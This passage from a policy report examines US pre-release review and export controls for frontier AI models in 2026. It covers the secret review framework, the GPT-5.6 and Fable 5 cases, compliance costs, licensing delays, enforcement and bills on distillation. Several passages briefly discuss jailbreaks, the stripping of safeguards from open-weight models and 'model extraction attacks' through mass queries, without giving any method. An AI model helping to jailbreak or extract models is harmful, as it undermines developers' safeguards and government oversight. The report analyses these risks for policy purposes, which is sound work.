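| Time limit | 90 days, with pauses | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
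| If agencies disagree | Appeals up to the president | No set procedure |
| If the developer objects | Written reasons and an appeal within Commerce | No appeal, and no right that a court could enforce under the order |
| If the developer goes ahead anyway | Civil or criminal penalties | No penalty under the order |

The missing appeal may not matter to a developer that takes part willingly. It matters more if officials keep raising new concerns after the 30 days, because the order gives the developer no way to make them finish. The Congressional Research Service points to the opposite danger, that major developers may decline to take part or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order came with no new funding, and that storing details of many advanced models on government systems could attract attackers.

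### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left the details to a framework, which the White House said it completed by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials explained the framework to staff from selected companies. Semafor reported that the leading developers had not seen the details before that day, and that the framework would probably mirror tests already under way.

What the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings, who told Axios that during the 30 days the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. It isn't clear whether the limit on employees applies to the government's staff, the developer's or both. The order addresses the risk from insiders, which suggests that the limit applies to at least the government's staff. If it also applied to the developer's, engineers there might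 have to stop using the model in their own work for a month.

Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. This brings in more expertise, but a developer may not know whose decision is final if, for example, the NSA is satisfied and a White House adviser is not. The order names the NSA director only as the person who decides which models are covered.

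Cato Institute (2026) objects that because the framework is secret, outsiders will not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

Even if the tests must be secret, that doesn't explain why the time limits or the names of the deciding officials should be too. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified and publishing a simpler test of computing power or capability, so developers can tell whether to expect a review.

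The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner listed its open questions. No later release or revision is known.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like the order's four steps before the framework existed. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the launch.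 Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

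CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI had received no public order and would have faced no penalty under the executive order for launching to everyone on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It had begun sharing the model with officials before Commerce acted against Anthropic, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of its cooperation.

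But by late June OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. Less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Fable 5 offline, and those controls were still in force when the preview began. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. One release is not quite enough evidence for that, since nobody has tested what happens when a developer declines. Still, OpenAI accepted limits it did not want, and wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". A company in its position could refuse, but it would risk its main product.

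Practice in this case also differed considerably from the written order. Under the order, the White House offices that made the request have only an advisory role in deciding which models are covered, and CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, has no stated role. The NSA director had no publicly reported part in the case, and the agencies still had more than a month to finish the benchmark. The Paris bank had no published procedure for requesting early access.

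### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October President Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

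The Super Intelligence Force has no publicly reported role in reviewing models before release or before foreign access. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the force's vice chairs, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

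That system could affect reviews indirectly. In June, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury secretary by telephone. A regular reporting channel might let technical staff examine such a warning before a cabinet member acts on it.

### Testers from allied governments

Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Fable 5 under the June order, tests frontier models for the British government, sometimes before release. Sharing a model with the institute can make it safer, because a second team of experts may find a bypass that American testers missed, and British officials can warn the country's banks and hospitals of coming risks.

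It is unclear whether the institute can see a model early under the new arrangement. The executive order does not require trusted partners to be American, but it does not state that foreign governments qualify. The people who briefed Axios in August could not say whether they do. The European Union declined to comment on the framework, and the British government did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Even if the institute were not a trusted partner, a developer might want to show it a model during the 30 days of American review. The confidentiality terms, which are not public, could prevent this.

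Secrecy alone is a weak reason to exclude British testers, because the NSA already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with its British counterpart. Caution is still reasonable, since testers need a version with weakened safeguards, which is more dangerous than the product on sale, and every additional group with access adds to the risk of a leak. American officials may also want to repair their own systems before telling anyone else about a new ability.

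The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the British testers work through a monitored account. Under current rules, such access probably does not count as an export. But if officials took the view they took in June, the institute would need a licence, and a decision could take 90 days, while the American review lasts only 30. The model might already be on sale by the time the British testers got permission. A standing exception for named government testers in allied countries would avoid the delay, and officials could agree security conditions with each institute in advance.

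## What compliance requires of companies

Suppose the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a frontier model on the control list and required a licence before any foreign person could use it, even through a hosted account. A customer such as a bank in Paris would mostly just have to wait. The developer would have to find out which of its other customers, resellers and employees are foreign, and later prove to BIS that it had checked.

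### The developer's work

The developer would first determine whether the rule covers its model. If the rule sets a compute threshold, the developer can check its own training records, but if the definition is unpublished, like the one in the August framework, it has to ask the government. It would have to repeat this step for each new version.

The developer must next determine which users are foreign. For a company, it needs the place of incorporation and perhaps the ultimate parent, which public registers often list. For an individual, it needs citizenship and immigration status, which are not in any public register.

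The company then has to build controls that can block one group of users without cutting off the rest, write matching duties into its contracts with resellers, and apply for licences. American exporters must also keep records for five years. These are mainly invoices and shipping papers for a machine tool, but for a hosted model they might include who used it, from where and under which licence, and, for some users, the prompts and answers.

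### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

The June order took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company would have needed proof of Americans' status already on file to keep serving them that evening.

Asking for identity documents after the letter arrived would not have prevented the shutdown, because Anthropic would have had to block each user until it had checked their documents. It could then have readmitted Americans gradually, which might have shortened the outage for them, but it would have collected identity documents from a huge number of people for a restriction that lasted 18 days.

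Choosing which document to check is also hard. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that in most US states a driving licence doesn't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get one. A passport shows citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. A French citizen with US permanent residency is also not a foreign person under the export rules, so a developer that relied on passports would lock that customer out by mistake. The developer would also have to repeat the check, because people's status changes.

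### What Anthropic changed in the data it collects

Anthropic added identity checks to its privacy policy that summer, and some accounts treat them as a response to the order. HSF Kramer wrote that the company had updated the policy so it could collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 returned after the introduction of a "nationality-verification regime".

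Anthropic published its new policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and the policy took effect on 8 July. These dates do not support the claim that the order prompted the policy. The policy's wording appears on ConductAtlas, which compares versions of companies' policies. It says Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity, and may then collect an image of a government document, the information on it, a photo or video of the user and a template of the user's face. The clause does not mention nationality, although a passport would reveal it.

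According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18, and in April 2026 that the company Persona would check some users' documents and selfies. An Anthropic engineer wrote that the update affected only a small subset of users and was unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's return describes a new classifier and closer work with the government but does not mention a nationality check.

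The new checks would not have been enough in June. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts, which leaves out business plans and the platform that software companies build on. Anthropic could probably use the same system to enforce a future nationality rule on consumers, since its *Identity verification* lists meeting its "legal and safety obligations" as one purpose of the data.

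Collecting facial data also creates a legal risk. In Illinois, a company that mishandles biometric data can owe $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) describes the concerns about such data.

### When a customer builds the model into its own product

If an Ohio software company builds a frontier model into a fraud-detection tool and sells the tool to 200 banks, each with 500 staff who use it, the model has 100,000 users. The model's developer sees only one customer, a company incorporated in the United States, and doesn't know any of the users' names.

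Each company in this chain can check only the people it deals with directly. So the developer would have to require the software company by contract to screen its bank customers, and the software company would have to require the banks to screen their staff. A cloud reseller adds another layer. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 30 June, it could give a date for Fable 5's return to its own products but not to theirs.

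The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for indirect routes to the restricted models. A program may request a model by an alias, such as a name that always points to the newest version, or switch to another model when the first is busy. A company could then start using a restricted model without anyone deciding to. The firm also suggested mapping which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it.

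AI agents make this harder. If an agent reviews the Ohio company's code every night, no person is operating it as it runs. The company would need to know whether the rule depends on the person who set up the agent, the Canadian contractor whose code it reads or the manager who opens its report in the morning.

Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the monitoring company APIContext, told SC Media UK that restricting access by nationality "sounds straightforward", but that development teams, suppliers and customers are inherently international. A bank can list its own employees' nationalities fairly easily, but would find it much harder to list those of the staff at every supplier whose software calls the model.

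### Planning for sudden loss

On 12 June the programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply shortly before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. A minute later it received an error message that the model was unavailable, with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

A person who reads that message can switch models, but a program that checks payments overnight might stop unless its developers had planned for the error. Switching automatically also has risks, because the older model may miss fraud that the newer one caught, or the bank's contracts may not allow the older model to handle customer data. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their policies, customer commitments and testing procedures before rerouting any work.

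The Paris bank could do all of this in advance by approving a second model, testing it on real cases every few months and practising the switch. The second model should come from a different developer, and preferably a different country, since one order might cover several American models. Keeping a second model ready doubles some of the bank's testing work, even if the cutoff never comes. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance software company IO, told SC Media UK that businesses had rarely stress-tested their dependence on a few AI providers.

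Before an order arrives, a developer can sort its business customers, keep an older model ready and write contracts that settle who bears the loss. It can also build separate switches for consumer accounts, business accounts and its own staff, so that it can comply with an order about one group without shutting out the others.

### Foreign staff

Nationality rules affect many researchers inside AI laboratories. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the export-control specialists Khawam and Schnabel cite a CSET estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

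These figures do not give the share of staff who would need a licence, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents and some foreign-educated ones are Americans. But the figures suggest that a ban on foreign staff would remove a substantial part of the workforce. According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June executive order, and that the industry persuaded them to leave the idea out.

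An employer may need a deemed-export licence for a foreign employee whose work involves controlled technology. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. While the application is pending, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for defence technology, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

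No control-list entry now covers model weights, but an engineer who tests an unreleased model with questions about weapons might receive an answer that is itself controlled technology.

Khawam and Schnabel would have laboratories use a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see what. Defence contractors and chip companies have used such plans for decades. The vetting would grow stricter with the harm a person's access could do:

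- Most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Staff who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have to answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would face continuous vetting based on the government's guidelines for security clearances, which cover debts and foreign loyalties as well.

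The laboratory would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a log of opened files would not include controlled information that a model writes on request.

The plan has the advantage of also covering American employees, who can steal weights as easily as foreigners can. But it would affect some employees more than others. A researcher with parents in Shanghai will report more travel and contacts than one with parents in Lyon, even if they are equally trustworthy. Prosecutors in the first Trump administration's "China Initiative" charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for US security clearances, told the paper that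 automated tools can find patterns but that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

State employment law also complicates vetting. California, where most frontier laboratories are based, requires employers that commission an outside background report to disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. A company may not want to show a suspected spy why it is suspicious. A presidential memorandum in early June listed vetting among the things national security agencies could help AI companies with. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would solve the employer's problem, but an innocent engineer who lost access might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake.

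The administration's attitude to foreign researchers has varied. A White House strategy in August promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in sciences important to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The previous year's National Security Strategy had described global talent as undercutting American workers.

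### How long licences take

Official figures show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been taking longer to process applications. In fiscal year 2023, it handled 37,943 applications, took 38 days on average and refused 2%, according to Marine Link. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. BIS calls this expeditious because the average is below the 90-day legal limit and a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work in late 2025.

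Companies describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 firms between January and March 2026, and 56% of those that answered put their average review at more than 180 days. A third reported more than 300 days. Some said delays were particularly long for deemed exports. The industry survey in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most respondents recalled that comparable licences used to take one to three months.

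Both surveys have an obvious bias. CSIS reached its respondents through trade associations with an interest in faster licences, and it acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. About two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry, and many sold to China. Chip makers' own data show a milder delay for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, with licences taking 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

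The official and industry figures could both be accurate, because BIS's average counts only the applications it has processed. If BIS decides nine applications in 30 days each and leaves another pending for two years, the average is still 30 days. The average mostly reflects easy cases, which would not include an application to share a frontier model.

The size of the backlog is not public. In a July letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. She also cited reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely, past the 90-day limit, and that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had never assessed its long-term staffing needs, although its funded positions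 had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013.

### An illustrative estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that filling in a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and keeping the records takes less than a minute, figures it repeated in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Both are averages for general forms that exporters of every kind of product use. An application for a frontier model would surely take longer, because it would need test results, a security plan and a description of the customer.

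Consider two imaginary developers under a rule that makes them check every user's nationality. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Yearly cost | Assumed unit cost | Large developer | Small developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core team and systems | $2 million for any developer | $2 million | $2 million |
| Checking users | $2.40 each | 50 million users: $120 million | 20,000 users: $48,000 |
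| Vetting foreign staff | $5,000 each | 300 people: $1.5 million | 5 people: $25,000 |
| Licence applications | $6,000 each | 500 applications: $3 million | 10 applications: $60,000 |
| Total | | $126.5 million | $2.13 million |
| Share of revenue | | 0.6% of $20 billion | 10.7% of $20 million |

The $2.40 per check is $2 for an automated document check plus 40 cents for human review, assuming one check in 50 needs a $20 human review. The $6,000 per application is 40 hours of work at $150 an hour. If each application took half an hour, as BIS estimates, the large developer's 500 applications would cost about $37,000 in total instead of $3 million.

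The core team is a fixed cost, and it makes up 94% of the small developer's bill. Checking users makes up 95% of the large developer's bill, and that cost grows with every new customer. The large developer pays far more in total, but the small one spends a much larger share of its revenue. A rule that covered only business customers would remove most of the large developer's cost and hardly change the small one's.

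Waiting can cost as much as the paperwork. If seven of the small developer's ten applications are for foreign companies that would each pay $500,000 a year, a 62-day wait postpones about $600,000 of revenue, and a 180-day wait postpones about $1.7 million. If the customers choose another supplier in the meantime, the developer loses the contracts. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey reported losing business because of delays. The table also leaves out the loss of users who quit because they don't want to send a picture of their passport to someone they don't know.

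### Ways to reduce the burden

Exempting allies would spare the Paris bank and its developer a licence application, but the developer would still have to screen users to know which are French and which are Russian. The exemption would also end checks on individual organisations within an allied country, any of which could pass its access to someone else. Warren made this complaint about chips after BIS gave the Emirati company G42 licence-free access despite reported concerns about diversion to China. BIS says its agreement with the United Arab Emirates has strong security conditions.

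Another option is to approve a trusted customer once and let it buy new models without applying again. The Commerce Department's 26 June list for Mythos 5 worked in a similar way, though for one model only. The list also covered the institutions' foreign employees, so the institutions did not have to sort staff by nationality. Under this approach, officials would not review each sale, so they could miss a new owner or a careless change in security. The government can also withdraw approval. BIS used to let certain chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licences, but it revoked those authorisations in 2025 and called them a loophole. An AI version should require customers to report changes of ownership, and officials should review each approval every year or so.

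Officials could instead license a class of use, such as defensive security work by banks. Britain has general licences of this kind for other goods, and the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* lists those in force. An exporter that meets the published conditions can use one without waiting for a decision on each sale. For AI, a general licence for consumer apps with full safeguards would save the large developer in the table most of its $120 million, because it would no longer need to check those users' passports. But officials would then rely on the safeguards and on what customers said about their plans, and a foreign intelligence officer could open an ordinary account. A general licence therefore suits models whose safeguards have held up well in tests.

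The remaining option is a deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has to meet the 90-day limit in its *Procedures for processing license applications*, but an applicant doesn't receive a licence if BIS misses it. A bipartisan bill from April 2026 would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, report to Congress and undergo an audit, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A stronger version would automatically approve any application still undecided on the 91st day.

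Automatic approval would give BIS a strong reason to hire enough staff, but until it did, the hardest cases would be the most likely to be approved without a decision. Officials might also refuse doubtful applications on day 89 to be safe, or pause the deadline by asking for more information. The risk of approval without a decision is tolerable for the bank's hosted account, which the developer can close later, but an application for a copy of the weights should never be approved just because BIS didn't have time to review it.

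## Whether the requirement can be enforced

If the Paris bank got an account without the required review, US officials would have to find out before they could punish anyone, and that takes records and staff. Even if every developer obeyed the law, a foreign intelligence service might get similar abilities by stealing a model, copying one or downloading a Chinese one. Whether compliance keeps a dangerous ability from the people the government fears depends mostly on what those people can get elsewhere.

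### What a violation can cost

Under ECRA, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations* gives the dollar figure, which dates from January 2025. The figure still applies because the government shutdown in late 2025 left officials without the price data needed for a 2026 adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

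BIS can impose these fines even on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million. Individuals can also face up to 20 years in prison (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could hurt a developer with many foreign customers far more than a fine.

It is unclear how the civil maximum would apply to a hosted model. If the Paris bank paid $500,000 a year for its account, the maximum would be twice that value, or $1 million. A consumer who pays $20 a month spends only $240 a year, so the fixed figure of about $374,000 would apply instead. No public case has settled how to count violations. If 1,000 such consumers lacked licences, the maximum would be about $374 million if BIS counted each account as one violation, and absurdly large if it counted each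 prompt.

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, thinks the maximum fines are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. His boss, Kessler, called the penalties before the current administration "anemic" in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

Recent fines have been larger. In early 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million for illegal exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The company had sent the equipment through South Korea, but BIS decided that the work done there had not made it a Korean product. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that BIS settles most cases for less. The settlement also required audits and included a suspended export ban. BIS also fined Cadence, which makes chip-design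 software, $95 million for exports to listed companies, and Exyte $1.5 million for failing to prevent local transfers to such companies.

A frontier developer is more like Applied Materials than like a smuggler. It has a known address, American assets and investors who follow the news, so existing penalties would probably be enough to make most developers take a clear rule seriously. Those penalties would do less to deter a foreign customer who lies to the developer and never visits the United States.

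### The evidence officials would need

Exporting a machine tool leaves shipping papers, customs declarations and witnesses who handled the crate, but an adversary who prompts a public model leaves "minimal independently discoverable forensic evidence", according to Just Security. Nearly all the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

The most useful records are the developer's access logs, although they cannot show who was at the keyboard. Officials would also need the developer's customer records, including each company's owners and the checks the developer made before opening the account. Comparing the two can reveal problems. For example, if a Paris bank has approval for 40 staff but the logs show 400 users, officials should ask the bank to explain the difference.

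Logs can be incomplete, so officials would need audits as well. An outside auditor could check a random sample of accounts against the licences. Auditors could also pose as customers who should be refused, apply for accounts, and record how many applications succeed. This would test the controls without waiting for a real violation.

Whistleblowers can report things that logs don't contain, such as a manager telling staff to stop asking who owns a customer. Employees are more likely to come forward if the law protects them from dismissal and they can contact the government directly.

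Most of the evidence about a copy of the weights in Paris would be in the bank's records. American officials would need the bank's permission, and probably the French government's, to inspect the computers. A licence could require that permission in advance.

In June 2026, anyone with a subscription could confirm that Anthropic had obeyed the order, because Fable 5 stopped working for everyone. Compliance with an order that removed only foreign users would have been much harder to verify, because Americans would have noticed no change and only Anthropic could have said how many foreign users it had missed.

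### The enforcement budget

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the export lawyer Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. It has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which the Office of Management and Budget describes as the largest increase in the bureau's history.

The money would pay for 1,077 positions, compared with the 585 that GAO counted in fiscal 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialised engineers, who would advise on licences and testify in criminal trials.

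Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Applied Materials fine gives this some support, since it exceeded the bureau's budget for the year. But fines go to the Treasury, and cases of that size are rare.

BIS polices every kind of controlled export, and the request is mainly about keeping chips out of China. Enforcing a rule on frontier models would be a smaller job in one respect, because only a handful of companies make them. A few dozen engineers able to read access logs and inspect security systems might be enough to monitor those companies closely. The developers would still have to do most of the customer screening.

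### The record on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its enforcement of those controls is the closest available evidence on whether a review requirement could be enforced. Dennis counts four federal smuggling cases since November 2025, involving eleven defendants and about $974 million in chips and servers.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Value |
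| --- | --- | --- |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped a shipment of 50 newer chips | $3.89 million in payments |
| Hao Global, Texas | A shell company exported Nvidia chips under false labels | $160 million, including attempted exports |
| Supermicro servers | A company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent some on to China | $510 million sent on |
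| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers went to China through Malaysia | $300 million |

The total is only a rough guide, because it adds payments in one case to the value of goods in the others. Most of it is also based on allegations. The owner of Earthmade Computer was arrested only on 1 October, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

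The defendants in the Supermicro case include a co-founder of the company and the general manager of its Taiwan office. Supermicro says it is cooperating with law enforcement, but it had broken export rules before, according to Gerut (2026) in Fortune. MLex reports in *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* that a consultant to the company has pleaded guilty. The Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

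The cases show that investigators can trace complicated sales and charge senior people, but that a great deal of hardware can get through first. By the time of the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China, and the arrests did not bring them back. Nobody can tell from the number of cases what share of smuggling investigators catch, because the number of shipments they missed is unknown.

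Models are harder to police than chips. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than that of a server, and unlike a smuggled chip, the stolen file can be copied again and again. The US government can also press the countries that chips pass through. In its November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. Such pressure would do less to control remote access to a model, because a user can send it prompts without shipping anything through those countries.

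Hosted models are easier to control in other ways. Chips pass through many resellers, any of which may be dishonest, while a hosted model stays with the developer and its cloud partners. The developer can also close a customer's account, whereas Nvidia cannot normally switch off a chip in someone else's data centre. The record on chips is therefore a fairly good guide to what might happen with private transfers of weights, but it probably understates how enforceable the requirement would be for hosted access.

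### What obedience achieves

If every developer follows the rule and the government refuses a foreign customer, the effect of the refusal depends on how that customer would have received the model.

| | Hosted access | Weights sent privately | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a refusal prevents | Use through that account | That customer's copy | Nothing, after publication |
| Who can see misuse | The developer | Mostly the customer | Often nobody |
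| Can officials reverse an approval? | Yes, by having the developer close the account | Only with the customer's cooperation | No |
| When a review helps most | Before the account opens and during use | Before the transfer | Before publication |

The requirement is hardest to enforce for models with published weights. Users can jailbreak or retrain an open-weight model, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, so reviewers should assume that its safeguards will be gone.

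Khawam nevertheless argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a technology has to pass through and where a government can intervene. The way developers make and distribute open models suggests a few possible chokepoints.

The first point at which a review could be enforced is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copy. American export rules exclude published material, and the August framework leaves out open models, so a compulsory review at this stage would need new rules and would have to survive a free-speech challenge. It would also apply only to developers under American control, so it would not cover a model from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

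Computing power is another point of control. Anyone can download a very large model, but running it for many users takes many advanced chips, and training its successor takes far more. The November rule on remote computing targets this need for chips. It could slow a large Chinese company but would do little to stop a small group that needs to run one copy for a few days.

A government could also control private versions of open models, such as the retrained hacking tools that the fine-tuning allowance in ECCN 4E091 would have let through. The public can't download these versions, so a licence requirement could still keep them from foreign buyers even though the original models are freely available.

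American officials can also regulate the American companies that host open models. Axios reported that officials have considered letting companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That might protect American users, but it would not stop a foreign army from obtaining an American model.

### Leaks that a review would leave open

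A licensing rule binds the developer and its customers, but not someone who steals the weights. A review could help indirectly by requiring good security at both the developer's data centre and the bank's as a condition of approval. But a model can be stolen before its developer applies to export it, so security inside the laboratory matters even when there is no foreign customer.

Distillation does not require access to the weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) states that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy its Claude models through large volumes of requests and added new safeguards. A copy made this way usually has only some of the original's abilities. A customer review would stop a known rival from opening an account in its own name, but if the rival used somebody else's account, the developer would have to detect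 the pattern of requests.

An approved customer can also resell or share its access. The developer may see an account in Singapore that pays on time and not know that its user works for a company the government refused. Regular checks on use can catch some of this, which is another reason a single review at the start is not enough.

The last leak involves no violation at all, because a refused customer can simply use a foreign model of similar ability.

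### Two bills on distillation

Two bills in Congress address copying and resale more directly. Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April, and it went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. PolicySoup's *S. 5252* (2026) lists a bipartisan Senate bill with the same purpose, introduced on 5 August and sent to the Banking Committee. Neither is known to have had a vote in its full chamber, and both face the same January 2027 deadline as the other pending bills.

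The House bill calls unauthorised distillation a "model extraction attack". The term applies when someone extracts a closed American model's abilities in order to build or improve another model, and gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks the owner's terms to do so. Officials could infer that purpose from the evidence as a whole, such as the volume and timing of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

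This definition gives developers a lot of influence over what counts as an attack. A customer could safely train models on the answers from a developer's AI system if the developer's terms allowed it, but doing so could become an attack under a national security law if the developer changed its terms the next day. The definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign company that carries out an attack, so a French laboratory could qualify as well as a Chinese one.

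The bill addresses resale by separately defining a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to entities of concern so they can use models the owner's location restrictions would deny them. It exempts services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

The Secretary of State would have to assess who had carried out attacks or sold such accounts within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The assessment would include, as far as possible, the number of attempts in the previous two years and compare ways of detecting them. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update them each year for three years. The public part of the report could be valuable, because most of the current evidence on distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims.

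The bill would identify offenders after the fact. It would not make the Paris bank wait for permission, so it could supplement a review but not replace one.

The administration could act against Chinese companies without either bill. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some of them on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Zhou reported that by mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation. A listing would make it harder for a company to buy American technology, but people could still use the models it had already published.

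### How far behind the alternatives are

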